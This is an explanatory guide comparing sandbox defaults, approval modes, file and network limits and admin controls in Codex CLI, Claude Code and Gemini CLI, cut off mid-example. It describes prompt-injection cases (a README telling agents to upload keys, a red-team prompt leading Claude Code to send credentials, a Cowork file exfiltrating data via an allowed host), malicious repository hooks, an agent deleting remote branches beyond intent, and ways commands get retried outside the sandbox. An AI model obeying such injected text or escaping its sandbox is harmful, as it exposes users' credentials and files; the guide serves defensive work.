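# Sandbox defaults in Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI

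## What is a sandbox in a coding agent, and what counts as its default?

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model work on software. It can read and edit files and run commands in a shell, the text interface developers use to start other programs. Many such agents run on the developer's own computer with the developer's access rights. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A command the model proposes can run tests, but it can also delete a home directory or send a password file to a stranger. A sandbox limits what a command can do with files, the network and processes. The operating system, a container (an isolated environment on the same machine) or a virtual machine enforces these limits regardless of what the model intended.

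Three of these agents come from companies that also build the models. OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025 and still develops it as open source, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) by Michael Bolin, an engineer at the company. Anthropic is also actively developing Claude Code, but as closed source. *The Anatomy of Claude Code And How To Build Agent Harnesses* is based on code that someone at Anthropic uploaded by mistake. Google's Gemini CLI is open source and was at version 0.64.0 in October 2026, according to Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*. Google now serves it only to organisations with a licence and people with an API key, and has moved individual account holders to a successor, Antigravity CLI. All three agents change quickly (Gemini CLI has a new release every week), so a statement about a default needs a version or a date.

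### From the model's request to a running process

Suppose a developer starts an agent in a project directory, called the workspace, and types "run the tests and fix whatever fails". The message goes first to the harness, the local program that passes messages between the user and the model and carries out the model's tool calls. The model normally runs on its provider's servers and has no direct contact with the developer's machine.

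The harness builds a prompt. According to Bolin, the prompt in Codex CLI includes a list of tools, including a shell tool that takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. It also includes a message that describes the sandbox and when the model should ask for permission, followed by the current directory and the user's input. The sandbox description is ordinary text, so it influences which commands the model requests but does not enforce the sandbox's restrictions.

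The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. Here the tool call is structured text that names the shell tool and gives the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The command has not yet run on the developer's machine. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers building their own harness, stresses that the company's servers only return the command and the developer's software runs it. The guide also warns developers to sandbox every command or check it against strict lists before running it.

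Next the harness determines whether to run the command by checking it against any rules the user has stored and the permission mode, the setting that controls which actions run without an approval prompt. An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow an action before it runs. If the user refuses, the command does not start, and the harness reports the refusal to the model.

If the command passes this step, the harness starts a process. Without a sandbox, that process has all the rights of the developer's account. A sandbox limits it to a boundary, which is the set of files and network hosts that the command can read, change or reach. The harness supplies this boundary and starts the process through a primitive, the operating-system feature that enforces it. The boundary also applies to any programs the command starts. For example, `npm test` runs the project's test script, which may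 start dozens of other programs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit the boundary. When one of them tries to open a file outside it, the operating system refuses that single operation and the program gets an error, typically "Operation not permitted".

The harness appends the command's output, including any errors, to the conversation and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. A single request to fix failing tests can easily take thirty passes, each with its own command, approval decision and process.

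### Why approval and sandboxing are separate controls

Approval is a single decision about the text of a command, made before the process starts. A sandbox applies while the process runs, to every file it opens and every connection it attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI both make this distinction. Anthropic writes in its guide to isolating Claude Code that permission modes determine whether a call runs, and isolation restricts what the command can access once it does. According to a University of Vermont support page, Claude Code checks permission rules inside its own process, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox's limits regardless of what the command does.

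The two controls also work from different information, which is the main reason neither can replace the other. Someone who approves `npm test` sees only that command, but it runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test", which the agent may have recently edited. The kernel can check every operation but not its purpose. It allows a command that deletes the source directory because the directory is inside the workspace, whether the developer asked for a clean rewrite or the model confused two folders. According to Anthropic's guide, every form of isolation it covers has similar limits, since an agent can still damage the project if it is writable and leak anything it can read if the network is open.

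The approver can be a person, a stored rule ("always allow `git status`"), or a second model. OpenAI (2026) describes a reviewing agent that receives the planned action with some recent context and approves it if the risk is low or the user has clearly authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, that replaces the human approver. Such automatic reviewers exist because people tire of clicking "allow" and stop reading. They also make mistakes, and they do not change the sandbox boundary. Without a sandbox, each approved command still runs with the developer's full rights.

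In practice, the companies trade approval prompts against sandboxing. OpenAI presents its sandbox as a way to reduce approval fatigue, because the agent can do routine work within limits the user has already accepted and stop only when it needs to go beyond them. This is reasonable when the limits are tight, but turning off the prompts with no sandbox at all is a poor choice, because then only the model's own judgement protects the user's files from a bad command.

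### Around each command, or around the whole program

A per-command sandbox encloses each shell command but not the harness, while a whole-process sandbox encloses the harness and everything it starts.

A per-command sandbox leaves gaps that the word "sandboxed" tends to hide, because an agent has other tools besides the shell. The harness often reads and edits files itself, without starting a command. It may also run hooks, which are scripts the user has set to run at certain moments, and use MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Bolin states that Codex does not sandbox tools from MCP servers, which have to provide their own safeguards. Anthropic lists file tools, MCP servers and hooks as running directly on the host when Claude Code's built-in sandbox is the only one on. A malicious MCP server therefore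 has the user's full rights even if every shell command is tightly sandboxed.

A whole-process sandbox closes those gaps, but it is less convenient and can't be as tight. The harness has to contact the model, sign in, and save its settings and session files, so the boundary must allow all of this, including access to at least the company's servers. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* gives a reason for sandboxing single tools instead: the parts of the program that draw the interface and load the configuration work better with direct access to the local machine.

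A sandbox protects the user's machine and accounts, but neither kind keeps data from the model's provider. If a command prints the contents of a private key, the harness includes that output in the next prompt and sends it to the provider. Blocking the command's network access doesn't prevent this, because the harness makes the connection.

### What can go wrong

The plainest danger is that the model does damage while trying to help. Anthropic gives an example adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Anthropic classes this as overeager behaviour and reserves "honest mistake" for an agent that misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by taking a shared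 resource for a test copy. The distinction matters for training a model but hardly matters for a sandbox, because in both cases the model is trying to help and nobody is attacking. Where the damage occurs matters more. These branches were on another machine, so limits on local files would not have protected them, but blocking the connection to that server would have.

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a developer asks the agent to try out a new library, and the library's README file tells AI assistants to upload the machine's access keys as part of the installation. The harness appends the file to the prompt like any other tool output, so the attacker's sentences reach the model in the same stream of text as the developer's. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also uses a poisoned README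 as its example, and points out that the connector which fetches the file can pass every malware check because the harm is in the file's content. The programmer Simon Willison worries more about injection than about accidental damage, with good reason, since an attacker looks for weak spots in the boundary that an accident would hit only by chance.

The user is another source of risk, and Anthropic lists user misuse alongside model misbehaviour and external attackers. A careless user may tell the agent to run a destructive command, or approve one, without understanding it. A deceived user is harder to guard against. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among its routine steps was an instruction to send the employee's credentials to an outside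 server, and the agent followed it. An approval prompt is weak protection here because the deceived user is the one who decides whether to approve. An automatic reviewer that checks whether the user wanted the action can also be misled, because the user did submit the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment protect against this kind of attack, either by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or by blocking the outgoing connection.

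### The four parts of a default

The default worth comparing is the complete behaviour of a fresh installation, in a given version on a given operating system, before the user or an employer has changed anything. People usually compare only whether the sandbox is "on by default", but a tool can have its sandbox on and still let every command read the whole disk, or silently run without the sandbox when a software package is missing. The complete default breaks down into four questions.

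1. Is the sandbox on at first run? A company can ship a sandbox and leave it off until the user finds the setting, so its presence in the documentation settles nothing. The permission mode has a default of its own, and a release can change that default while the sandbox stays as it was.

2. What boundary does it set? This covers which files a command can read, which it can change, and which hosts it can contact. Suppose a boundary confines changes to the workspace but allows all reading and all network traffic. It stops a stray deletion in the home directory and does nothing about a stolen key, since theft needs only a readable secret and a way out.

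3. What happens if it cannot start? The machine may lack a required package, or its operating system may have no suitable primitive, or a security policy may forbid the one it has. A tool that then runs commands without the sandbox fails open; one that refuses to run them fails closed. Failing open is dangerous mainly for users who believe that they have protection, and a clear warning removes part of that danger. Failing closed has a price as well. Anthropic ran the first version of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, entirely inside a virtual machine, and found that any failure while the machine started up made the product unusable.

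4. What happens when a command is blocked? Often the command is legitimate, such as an installation that needs to download something. The harness can simply hand the error to the model, which looks for another way. It can offer to run the command again with a wider boundary, for that one run. Or it can offer to run it again with no sandbox. Both kinds of offer bring approval back in, and the boundary is then only as firm as whoever or whatever answers. Anthropic says so of its own design: a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides, command by command, whether to apply it, and a persuasive injected prompt or one tired click can get a command past it.

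## Is the sandbox on at first run?

Of the three agents, only Codex CLI sandboxes commands on a fresh installation. Claude Code and Gemini CLI each include a sandbox, but it is off until someone enables it.

### Codex CLI: on, in one of two modes

Codex applies its sandbox automatically when the user is in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI. It has three sandbox modes:

- `read-only`: the agent can inspect files, but it needs approval to edit a file or run a command.
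- `workspace-write`: the agent can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there without asking.
- `danger-full-access`: there is no sandbox.

Codex's starting mode depends on the folder, although OpenAI calls `workspace-write` the default for local work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex checks at launch whether the folder is under version control with a system such as Git. If it is, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with the `on-request` approval policy, under which the agent works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. For any other folder, it recommends `read-only`. Even a version-controlled folder may start in `read-only` until the user confirms that they trust it, either at an onboarding prompt or with the `/permissions` command.

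Scripts use a separate command, `codex exec`, which runs a task unattended. A change to the Codex source code, *fix(exec): skip git repo check when --yolo flag is used (#9590)*, shows that this command is stricter about the folder and exits with an error outside a Git repository. The user can skip the check with a dedicated flag or, since this change, by turning off the sandbox and approvals together.

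Codex CLI's default sandbox mode for scripts is less clear. OpenAI tells users to write `codex exec --sandbox workspace-write` for non-interactive runs but doesn't say which mode applies without the option. The advice would be unnecessary if scripts already started in `workspace-write`, so `read-only` is the likelier default. A script that has to write files can avoid depending on the default by setting its mode explicitly.

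### Claude Code: off until someone turns it on

According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, as of late November 2026, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless a settings file turns it on. Users usually do this through the `/sandbox` panel, which saves the choice for the current project only. To turn the sandbox on for every project, they have to add the setting to their personal settings file.

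Turning on the sandbox in Claude Code doesn't by itself remove approval prompts. Since version 2.1.324, sandboxed commands go through the normal permission checks unless the user also sets `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed`. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a security company's guide to administrators' settings, lists that setting as on by default, which was correct for earlier versions.

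New Claude Code users start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, but this mode doesn't turn the sandbox on. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, with a few exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. The name can be confusing because OpenAI also calls Codex's combination of `workspace-write` and `on-request` "Auto". That combination includes a sandbox and sends approval requests to the user by default.

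### Gemini CLI: two sandboxes, both off

Gemini CLI has an older sandbox around the whole process and a newer one, called tool sandboxing, around individual tools such as shell commands and file writes. The user can request the older one with the `--sandbox` flag, the `GEMINI_SANDBOX` environment variable or the `tools.sandbox` setting, in that order of precedence.

As of August 2026, Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists `false` as the default for `security.toolSandboxing`, which controls tool sandboxing. It gives no default for `tools.sandbox`, which it labels "legacy", but describes sandboxing in general as disabled by default. In its sandboxing guide, however, Google explains how to turn tool sandboxing off by setting `security.toolSandboxing` to `false` but not how to turn it on, so a reader would assume that it's already on.

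The configuration reference is better evidence than the guide because markers in its text show that a program generates its list of settings. The guide's instructions are ordinary prose, which can easily become outdated as the software changes. A fresh installation in August 2026 therefore had neither sandbox on.

### What happens when the user turns approvals off

Many users turn approval prompts off so that the agent can work unattended, which is when a sandbox matters most. Codex controls prompts and the sandbox separately. The option `--ask-for-approval never` stops the prompts but keeps the current sandbox mode. The option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (or `--yolo`) removes both.

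Gemini CLI also has a `--yolo` flag, which approves every tool call automatically. Google's configuration reference lists it among the ways to enable the sandbox. If that is right, the flag turns the sandbox on in Gemini CLI, even though it turns the sandbox off in Codex CLI.

However, the evidence for Gemini CLI's behaviour is only a single line outside the automatically generated list, and Google's sandboxing guide doesn't list `--yolo` as a way to turn the sandbox on. If the line is out of date, anyone relying on it has neither approvals nor a sandbox. It's safer to pass `--sandbox` as well and check the footer of the Gemini CLI window, which shows the sandbox status by default.

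Claude Code's equivalent, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, doesn't change the sandbox setting, so the sandbox stays off for a new user. Anthropic tells users to use the flag only when the whole program runs inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The built-in sandbox isn't enough because it covers only shell commands. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start with this flag under the root account, which has unrestricted rights over the machine.

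### What happens when the sandbox cannot start

On macOS, the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code need no extra software because both use one built into the system. On Linux, both tools rely on bubblewrap, a small program that runs a command with restricted access to files and the network, and many machines don't have it.

Codex uses bubblewrap for its sandbox if it is installed, and otherwise uses a helper that comes with Codex. The helper works only if the system lets ordinary users create user namespaces, the kernel feature behind this kind of isolation, which some Linux distributions restrict. According to OpenAI, Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't create a namespace.

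OpenAI doesn't say outright what happens to commands when the helper fails too, but Codex probably fails closed. For containers that block the sandbox, OpenAI tells users to let the container provide the isolation and to start Codex with `danger-full-access`. Users wouldn't need that mode if Codex dropped the sandbox by itself.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start. It displays a warning when this happens, according to PromptArmor. On Linux, the sandbox needs both bubblewrap and socat, a program that relays network connections. If a developer copies their settings to a new laptop but forgets to install these two packages, the warning is the only sign, and they may not read it, that every command is running with full rights even though the settings file has the sandbox turned on.

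According to Anthropic, if the setting `failIfUnavailable` is on, Claude Code instead exits with an error when the platform doesn't support the sandbox or a required program is missing. If the sandbox passes that check but fails later, Claude Code continues the session but refuses each command that should have run in the sandbox.

Google's Gemini CLI guide lists what each sandboxing method requires. For example, sandboxing with Docker or Podman, two programs that run containers, requires the program to be running already. The guide gives no general rule for what happens when a requirement is missing, but it suggests a test, which is to start Gemini CLI with the sandbox on and have it list the environment variables with "SANDBOX" in their names.

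### Can an organisation require the sandbox?

Anthropic documents the most complete controls. Administrators can deploy managed settings, whose on/off values override a developer's own. A strict policy needs three of them: `enabled` turns the sandbox on, `failIfUnavailable` prevents Claude Code from running unsandboxed when the sandbox is unavailable, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to `false`, stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. The third defaults to `true`, so if an administrator sets only the first two, the agent can still retry blocked commands outside the sandbox.

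Even under the strict policy, developers can exempt commands from the sandbox. Claude Code keeps a list of commands that run outside it, intended for tools such as Docker that don't work within it. When an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code ignores entries that come from a project's files, so a downloaded repository can't exempt its own commands. Entries in the developer's personal settings still count, and Anthropic acknowledges that administrators can't lock the list. Exempted commands still go through the normal permission checks.

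With `failIfUnavailable` on, Claude Code won't start on native Windows, because the built-in sandbox doesn't support it. An organisation that requires this setting would have to move its Windows developers to WSL2, which runs a Linux system inside Windows, or run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

Gemini CLI gives administrators less control. They can turn the sandbox on in a system-wide settings file, which overrides the user's and the project's files. But environment variables and command-line flags override every settings file in Google's order of precedence, and a developer can set `GEMINI_SANDBOX` to `false`. Developers can also use another variable to change where Gemini CLI reads its system-wide settings from. Administrators can therefore use the file to change the default, but can't make the sandbox compulsory unless the organisation also controls how developers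 start the program. The `security.disableYoloMode` setting in the same file blocks automatic approval even if the user passes the flag for it.

With Codex, the administrator's task is to keep the sandbox on. OpenAI refers to organisation-level constraints on sandboxing and approvals, which administrators write in `requirements.toml`. The constraints in OpenAI's security guide cover network access and who or what may review approval requests. Neither would by itself prevent a developer from choosing `danger-full-access`, so an organisation that wants to forbid full access should confirm that its version of Codex supports a rule against it.

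### One request, three agents

Suppose a developer with a Mac installs each agent, changes no settings and opens a JavaScript project that uses Git. They type "run the tests", and the model outputs a tool call to run `npm test`.

Codex may first ask whether the developer trusts the folder. Once they accept, it works in `workspace-write` mode and runs the tests without an approval prompt. The tests can write to the project and to temporary directories but can't use the network. If they need to download something, Codex asks the developer for permission. In a folder without version control, Codex would start in `read-only` mode and ask the developer before running the tests.

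Claude Code also asks whether the developer trusts the folder, and shows a one-time notice that the session is in auto mode. The classifier then decides whether `npm test` can run, and the developer normally sees no prompt. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Once the tests start, they can do anything the developer's account can do.

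Gemini CLI stopped accepting personal Google accounts in June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, so this example assumes the developer has a paid API key. Gemini CLI checks whether the developer trusts the folder, then prompts for approval to run `npm test`. If the developer approves, the tests run with the full rights of the developer's user account, as in Claude Code. Google's sandboxing guide uses "run the test suite" as an example of a request to make with the sandbox turned on.

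Suppose a bug in one test's clean-up step makes it try to delete a folder in the developer's home directory. Under Codex, the operating system blocks the deletion because the folder is outside the workspace. Under Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the deletion succeeds once the command has started.

Claude Code handles the same request differently when it runs from a script. According to Anthropic, since version 2.1.302 its scripted mode, `claude -p`, starts in Manual mode and denies any call that would need approval. The tests normally won't run until the developer adds a rule that allows them or selects auto mode. This is stricter than an interactive session, but once a rule allows `npm test`, the tests still run without a sandbox.

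The table shows whether the sandbox is on in a fresh installation, before the user or an employer changes anything. Codex's entries apply only if the sandbox can start.

| Tool and date of documentation | macOS | Linux and WSL2 | Native Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, June 2026 | On | On | On |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Off | Off | Not available |
| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | Off | Off | Off |

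## What can a sandboxed command read, change and reach?

With the sandbox on, all three agents let a command read most of the disk but write to only a few places. They differ mainly in network access. Codex CLI blocks it, Claude Code allows or blocks each host separately, and Gemini CLI's default macOS profile allows it. The table shows each tool's limits when the sandbox is on and the user has configured nothing else.

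| | Codex CLI (`workspace-write`) | Claude Code | Gemini CLI on macOS (`permissive-open`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Most of the disk | Most of the disk | Most of the disk |
| Change | Workspace and temporary directories, except protected paths | Workspace, the user's temporary directory and any directories the user has added, except protected paths | Workspace |
| Reach | No hosts | No hosts in advance; the permission mode decides on each new one | Any host |
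| Date of documentation | June and July 2026 | November 2026 | August 2026 |

On Linux, Gemini CLI's older sandbox is a container. A command inside it can access the project and anything else the user mounts, but not the rest of the disk.

### Reading

Anthropic's documentation says that sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read credential files. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade-press comparison of coding agents, cites two of the documentation's examples: `~/.ssh`, which holds keys for logging in to other machines, and `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds keys to an Amazon cloud account. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so sandboxed commands can also read secrets in environment variables, such as `GITHUB_TOKEN`, unless the user lists those variables.

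OpenAI is less explicit about Codex, but an example in its *Permissions* implies fairly clearly that commands can read files outside the workspace by default. The example limits file access to the workspace by starting from the standard workspace settings and adding a rule that denies access to the whole disk. That rule would be unnecessary if the standard settings already hid everything outside the workspace.

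Broad read access is useful because compilers, libraries and settings are scattered across the disk, but it doesn't have to include the whole home directory. OpenAI maintains a set of paths that common tools need, called `:minimal`, and a user can allow those and deny the rest. Claude Code has a similar option, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which hides the home directory and other places where people keep files. Anthropic had to exempt Git's personal configuration files so that Git would keep the user's name and settings. Other tools that keep settings in the home directory may need exceptions too, which is probably one reason neither company restricts reads this way by default.

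Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value when a request goes to a host the user has named. The command can then log in without having the credential. For encrypted connections, this replacement requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy read the traffic. On macOS, the command can't read a masked file at all.

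### Writing, and the paths that stay read-only

Codex and Claude Code both let commands write to the workspace and to temporary directories, which many build tools need. Inside the workspace, Codex keeps three paths read-only, along with everything under them, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*:

- `.git`, which holds the project's history and Git's settings. If `.git` is a small file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too.
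- `.codex`, if it exists as a directory.
- `.agents`, also if it exists as a directory.

The Codex sandbox blocks writes to all of `.git`, so `git add` and `git commit` fail inside it and need approval.

This protection exists because some project files run later, outside the sandbox. Git, for example, can run a script called a hook before each commit. If a sandboxed command could place a hook in `.git/hooks`, the hook would run with the developer's full rights the next time they committed from their own terminal. An agent's configuration carries the same risk. Anthropic warns that a session able to write to Claude Code's configuration files can leave behind hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that run unsandboxed at the next launch.

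Attackers can also put such a file in a repository before the developer downloads it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a repository's `.claude/settings.json` defined a hook, and Claude Code ran it at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before loading the project's configuration. The fix doesn't help if a command writes the same file in a folder the developer has already trusted, so the file needs write protection as well.

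Claude Code also has protected paths, and Anthropic says that adding a path to the list of writable directories can't unlock them. Its standalone sandbox runtime, which uses the same kind of isolation, protects Git hooks and, by default, Git's configuration file, but not the whole `.git` directory as Codex does, so it allows ordinary commits. Google's description of `permissive-open` mentions no protected paths inside the project.

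No list of protected paths can cover everything that might run later. For example, the agent needs to edit `package.json` as part of its job, and a developer who then types `npm test` in their own terminal runs whatever test command the file contains. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive. The sandbox only limits commands the agent runs inside it, so someone still has to review the agent's changes before running them outside the sandbox.

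### Reaching the network

Codex has the simplest default, since a command in `workspace-write` mode has no network access. The `network_access` setting gives commands unrestricted outbound access, so opening the network safely also requires the `network_proxy` feature, which limits that access to hosts on a list. Turning on `network_proxy` has no effect unless `network_access` is also on.

Claude Code's default is harder to state. Anthropic's engineering article describes the network as denied by default, but its settings reference shows that the outcome for a host that isn't on the user's list depends on the permission mode:

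- In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user.
- In auto mode, it checks the host against a list of domains allowed for that particular command.
- In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses the connection.
- In `bypassPermissions` mode, it allows the connection.

The last of these is a serious weakness for unattended work. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag selects `bypassPermissions` mode, and a developer might turn on the sandbox precisely because they plan to use that flag. The sandbox would then allow both broad reading and connections to any host, so a malicious command could read a key and send it away. The `strictAllowlist` setting, available since version 2.1.219, blocks every host that isn't on the allowlist, whatever the mode.

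A sandbox that limits network access to a list of hosts can still leak files through a host on the list. An outside researcher showed this with Claude Cowork, which had to be able to reach Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file gave Claude hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list. Anthropic now recommends treating each allowed domain as permission to use every function on it.

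OpenAI changes Codex's default of no network access for its own staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This is closer to Claude Code in Manual mode than to a closed network. It suggests that "off" is a cautious starting point for new users, and that developers who use the agent all day need more flexibility.

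Gemini CLI offers six profiles on macOS, which the user selects with the environment variable `SEATBELT_PROFILE`. The default, `permissive-open`, is the loosest. The first part of each name sets the file rules: `permissive` restricts writing, `strict` restricts reading and writing, and `restrictive` applies what Google describes only as "strict restrictions". The second part is either `open`, which allows all network access, or `proxied`, which sends traffic through a proxy.

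None of Gemini CLI's six profiles turns the network off, probably because they enclose the whole program, which needs a connection to contact its model. A developer worried about stolen keys should therefore choose `strict-proxied` and set the proxy to allow only the hosts they need.

Network rules can also block harmless local work. On macOS, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can't listen on a port or connect to a local server, so a test suite that starts its own web server fails until the user changes the `allowLocalBinding` setting. Allowing access to a socket, which is a channel between programs on one computer, can weaken the sandbox. For example, a command that can reach Docker's socket can control Docker, which runs outside the sandbox.

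### Which tools the boundary covers

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only its shell tools and a tool called Monitor. If a user adds `~/.ssh` to the sandbox's `denyRead` list, the operating system blocks sandboxed commands such as `cat ~/.ssh/id_rsa`, but the list doesn't apply to the separate Read tool. A permission rule that denies Read for the same path is better, because Claude Code applies it to the Read tool and also adds the path to the sandbox's list.

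Two newer settings, both off by default, confine the file tools more generally. `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` stops them from reading outside the workspace, and `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, available since version 2.1.314, does the same for writes. Claude Code itself enforces both settings, so they depend on the harness working correctly. The write setting does not cover MCP servers or hooks.

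According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox covers Codex's built-in file operations as well as commands, so the model can't get around the write limits by editing a file directly. MCP servers, connections to other apps, and tools that control a browser or the computer have separate controls. Codex always asks for approval before using an MCP tool that is declared destructive, but a malicious server can leave out the declaration. Running an MCP server in the sandbox gives stronger protection, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example that uses the `codex sandbox` command.

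Web search is another exception to Codex's closed network. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the model can read web pages even when commands have no network access. OpenAI says the index reduces exposure to prompt injection, but users should still treat the results as untrusted. If the user chooses full access, Codex switches to live results.

Gemini CLI's older sandbox encloses the whole program, so it also covers the file tools and any MCP server that the program starts on the same machine. Google doesn't say whether tool sandboxing covers MCP servers, so the older sandbox is the better choice for a user who relies on an unfamiliar server.

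### When a command needs more access

Under Codex's `on-request` policy, the user decides whether to approve a request to edit a file outside the workspace or use the network. If the user has turned on automatic review, a reviewing agent decides instead. It checks the request for data theft, credential searches, destructive actions and lasting damage to security, and refuses anything it rates as a critical risk. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

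Users can also write rules that allow commands starting with particular words to run outside the sandbox, prompt for approval or forbid them. OpenAI often prefers such rules to widening the boundary for every command. This makes sense for a narrow rule, such as one for `git commit`, but allowing everything that starts with `npm` would be a mistake because `npm` can run any script in the project.

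If a command only needs to connect to a new host, Claude Code can allow the connection and keep the file limits in place. If the sandbox blocks a command for another reason, the model can retry it and ask the harness to run it without a sandbox by setting `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. The permission mode and the user's stored rules determine who approves the retry.

Claude Code narrowly interprets the user's list of commands exempt from the sandbox. An entry for `docker *` doesn't exempt `npm ci && docker build .`, because `npm ci` isn't on the list. It also doesn't exempt a call that changes directory first. These checks make it harder to run another command outside the sandbox by combining it with an exempt one. Anthropic still calls the list a convenience and not a security boundary, and recommends adding a writable path instead when that is all a tool needs.

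Gemini CLI's sandbox expansion feature lets the user approve extra permissions for a single run of a command. When the sandbox blocks a command, or Gemini CLI detects beforehand that a command will need more access, it shows a dialog listing the extra permissions, such as access to a particular directory or the network. This is better than removing the sandbox, because the user can see what they are granting and the other limits still apply.

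However, sandbox expansion seems to be part of tool sandboxing, which is off by default. When the sandbox refuses an operation, Google's troubleshooting advice is to choose a more permissive profile or mount more files. Both require restarting the program with different settings.

### Codex permission profiles

Frequent exceptions are a sign that the sandbox boundary doesn't fit the project. Codex users can change the boundary with permission profiles, which are named sets of file and network rules. This newer system was in beta in July 2026. The three built-in profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, correspond to the older sandbox modes. Users can also write their own, preferably by extending a built-in profile so that protections such as the read-only `.codex` directory carry over.

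A profile for a JavaScript project could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "npm-project"

[permissions.npm-project]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.npm-project.filesystem]
"~/.npm" = "write"
"~/.ssh" = "deny"

[permissions.npm-project.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.npm-project.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

The `npm-project` profile lets commands write to npm's download cache, hides the user's SSH keys and allows connections only to the server that npm downloads packages from. When rules overlap, the one with the more specific path applies, and if two rules name the same path, `deny` applies. The user can test the profile on a Mac by running `codex sandbox macos --permissions-profile npm-project` followed by a command that the profile should block.

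Profiles don't combine with the older settings. If any loaded configuration file contains `sandbox_mode`, or the user passes `--sandbox`, Codex normally ignores the default profile and uses the older settings. OpenAI recommends `codex exec --sandbox workspace-write` for unattended runs, so a developer who follows that advice in a script loses the profile rule that hides their SSH keys.

Administrators can stop developers from choosing full access with either of two settings. `allowed_permission_profiles` makes Codex use profiles and forbids any that aren't on the list, including built-in ones. The older system has `allowed_sandbox_modes`, which OpenAI's own configuration uses to permit only `read-only` and `workspace-write`.

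### Installing a package

Suppose a developer on a Mac has the sandbox on in each agent and asks for a date library. The model requests `npm install date-fns`. The command has to download the package from `registry.npmjs.org` and write it to the workspace. By default, npm also keeps a cache in `~/.npm`, outside the workspace. A package can include an install script, so assume an attacker has added one that looks for SSH keys and uploads them.

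In Codex, the sandboxed command can't reach the registry. The model may request approval at once, since its prompt describes the sandbox, or it may try the command first and request approval after it fails. If the developer approves running the command outside the sandbox, the installation works, but the install script also runs outside the sandbox and can steal the keys. With the `npm-project` profile, the same command needs no exception. The script can't read `~/.ssh` and can reach only the registry.

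In Claude Code, a new user's session is in auto mode, so the classifier reviews the command first. The sandbox then allows the download if the registry is on the list of domains for that command. The script can read the keys but can't send them to the attacker's server. npm may still be unable to write to its cache, because permission to contact the registry doesn't make `~/.npm` writable. The developer can fix this by adding `~/.npm` to the writable paths. If they instead approve a retry without the sandbox, the script can send the keys anywhere.

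In Gemini CLI with `permissive-open`, the developer approves the command in the usual way and the sandbox allows the download. It also allows the theft, since the script can read the keys and contact any host. The sandbox still stops the script from changing files elsewhere, for example by adding a line to the developer's shell startup file.

With tool sandboxing, Gemini CLI detects when a command needs more access, as in Google's example of `npm install`, and shows the expansion dialog before running it. If the developer approves, the command gets the extra permissions for that run. Google describes the network permission only as "network access", so the developer would need to check whether the dialog limits it to the registry.

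## What enforces the limits on macOS and Linux?

On macOS, all three agents use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. Linux has no single equivalent. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, a guide to the browser's sandbox, lists seven mechanisms that Chromium chooses among depending on what the kernel supports. Codex CLI and Claude Code each combine several of these. All the sandboxes Google documents for Gemini CLI on Linux are containers.

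### How Seatbelt confines a command

Seatbelt needs a profile, which is a list of rules about what a process may do. The usual first rule denies everything. AI Engineer, in its account of a 2025 conference talk about Codex, points out that a command can't run with that rule alone, so the profile also has to allow whatever the command needs. A short profile for a project in `/Users/ana/app` could look like this:

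```scheme
(version 1)
(deny default)
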